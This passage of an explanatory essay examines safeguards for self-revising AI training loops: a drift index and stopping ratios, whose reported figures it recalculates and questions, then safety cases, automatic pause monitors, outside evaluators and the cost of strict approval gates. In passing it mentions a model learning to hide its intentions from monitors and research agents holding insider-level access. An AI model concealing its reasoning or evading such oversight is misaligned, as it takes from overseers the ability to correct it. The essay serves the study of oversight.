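The meaning term is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term compares recent answers as a group with the original ones. The structure term compares features such as length and number of lines, and the vocabulary term compares how often each word or part of a word appears. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and a danger threshold of 0.44 using examples that people labelled for drift.

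The system stops if drift passes the threshold, if quality barely changes for three cycles, or if an answer breaks all its explicit rules. It also stops when it predicts a high risk of losing earlier gains. To judge whether another cycle is worthwhile, Sahoo and colleagues divide the quality gained by the drift added:

ratio = (new quality − previous quality)/(new drift − previous drift)

If quality rises from 0.70 to 0.76 while drift rises from 0.10 to 0.14, the ratio of quality gained to drift added is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. If the next cycle brings quality to 0.77 and drift to 0.24, the ratio falls to 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The second cycle adds more drift for less improvement, which is a signal to stop.

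They also define a cumulative ratio, the total gain in quality divided by the total drift, but it can hide a bad step. If the first answer in this example had a quality of 0.65, the cumulative ratio would go from 0.5 to 0.79 and back to 0.5, so the loop would seem no worse off than before. The step-by-step ratio can also make a good step look bad. A cycle that raises quality by 0.02 and lowers drift by 0.04 gets −0.5, although it improves both. A program that uses the ratio would have to handle falling drift separately.

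The experiments covered 63 tasks in each of three fields:

| Field | Quality, first to last | Mean drift | Reported cumulative ratio | Mean gain divided by mean drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 170 |

Quality rose in all three fields while average drift stayed below the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues say the loop would probably have drifted more without the safeguards, but they did not run it that way, so the benefit of the safeguards is untested.

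The reported ratios are also hard to reconcile with the formula. An average of separate ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but the gap for truthfulness, 0.60 against 0.07, is very large, and the paper doesn't explain it. Per unit of drift, truthfulness improved almost as much as programming according to the reported ratios, but about a fifth as much according to the recalculated ones. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled within the cycle limit, 27.5% and 91.5%.

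A more basic problem is that distance from the first answer may be a poor measure of drift from a goal. Correcting a wrong proof may require a complete rewrite, which the index counts as drift. Changing a plus to a minus can ruin a correct proof and barely affect the index. The truthfulness results suggest that this matters in practice. The explicit rules caught 91 fabrications in the model's answers there, yet average drift was only slightly higher than in programming, where the model broke no rules.

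Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad reference point. In a loop that revises its own objective, a good revision should change which candidates win, so a high reading could reflect either a good revision or a bad one. The index is more useful for flagging changes for human review than for deciding whether to accept them.

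### Safety cases, outside evaluators and reporting

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader safeguard, calling for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organized, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" because unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

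Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble the smaller safeguards above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include write-once storage for agent records and a monitor that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from the people who monitor it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public.

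Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers' current safety cases about alignment have significant limitations. Evidence gathered with one evaluator may also not apply after a self-revising loop changes that evaluator. Developers would need to state which changes the safety case covers and reopen it when the loop goes beyond them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI's plan might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full.

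A company that writes its own safety case also has an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could examine a loop's final scores and the history of its objectives, including revisions the company rejected. Their independence would depend on what they could see and on whether they needed the company's approval to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

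Writing for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that would work reasonably well whether self-improvement is fast or slow. Regular reporting by companies would help fill the gap they found in public data on automated research. They also warn about insider-level access, which suggests that laboratories should restrict and monitor research agents as they would employees with the same access.

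Other proposals would bind several companies at once. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements based on what a system can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

### The cost of checking

These safeguards take time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company says its newer requirements also slow the release of models. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that all laboratories stop at the same thresholds because a developer that waits alone can lose ground to its competitors. The summary adds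 that OpenAI had not yet decided where the first threshold would be or how a laboratory would pass it.

Strict checks also reject good revisions. If 20 of 100 proposed changes to an objective are real improvements, a lenient check that accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones lets through 18 good changes and 8 bad ones. A strict check that accepts 50% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones lets through 10 good changes and about one bad one. The strict check loses eight improvements to avoid about seven mistakes. Adding more checks has a similar effect. If a revision has to pass four independent checks that each approve 90% of good revisions, about a third of the good ones fail.

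Whether a strict approval gate is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad revision does before someone notices it. A laboratory can use a lenient gate for a new proxy if it can rescore the candidates and restore the old proxy within a day. It needs a stricter gate if the change would affect the training of a model that later agents will run on.
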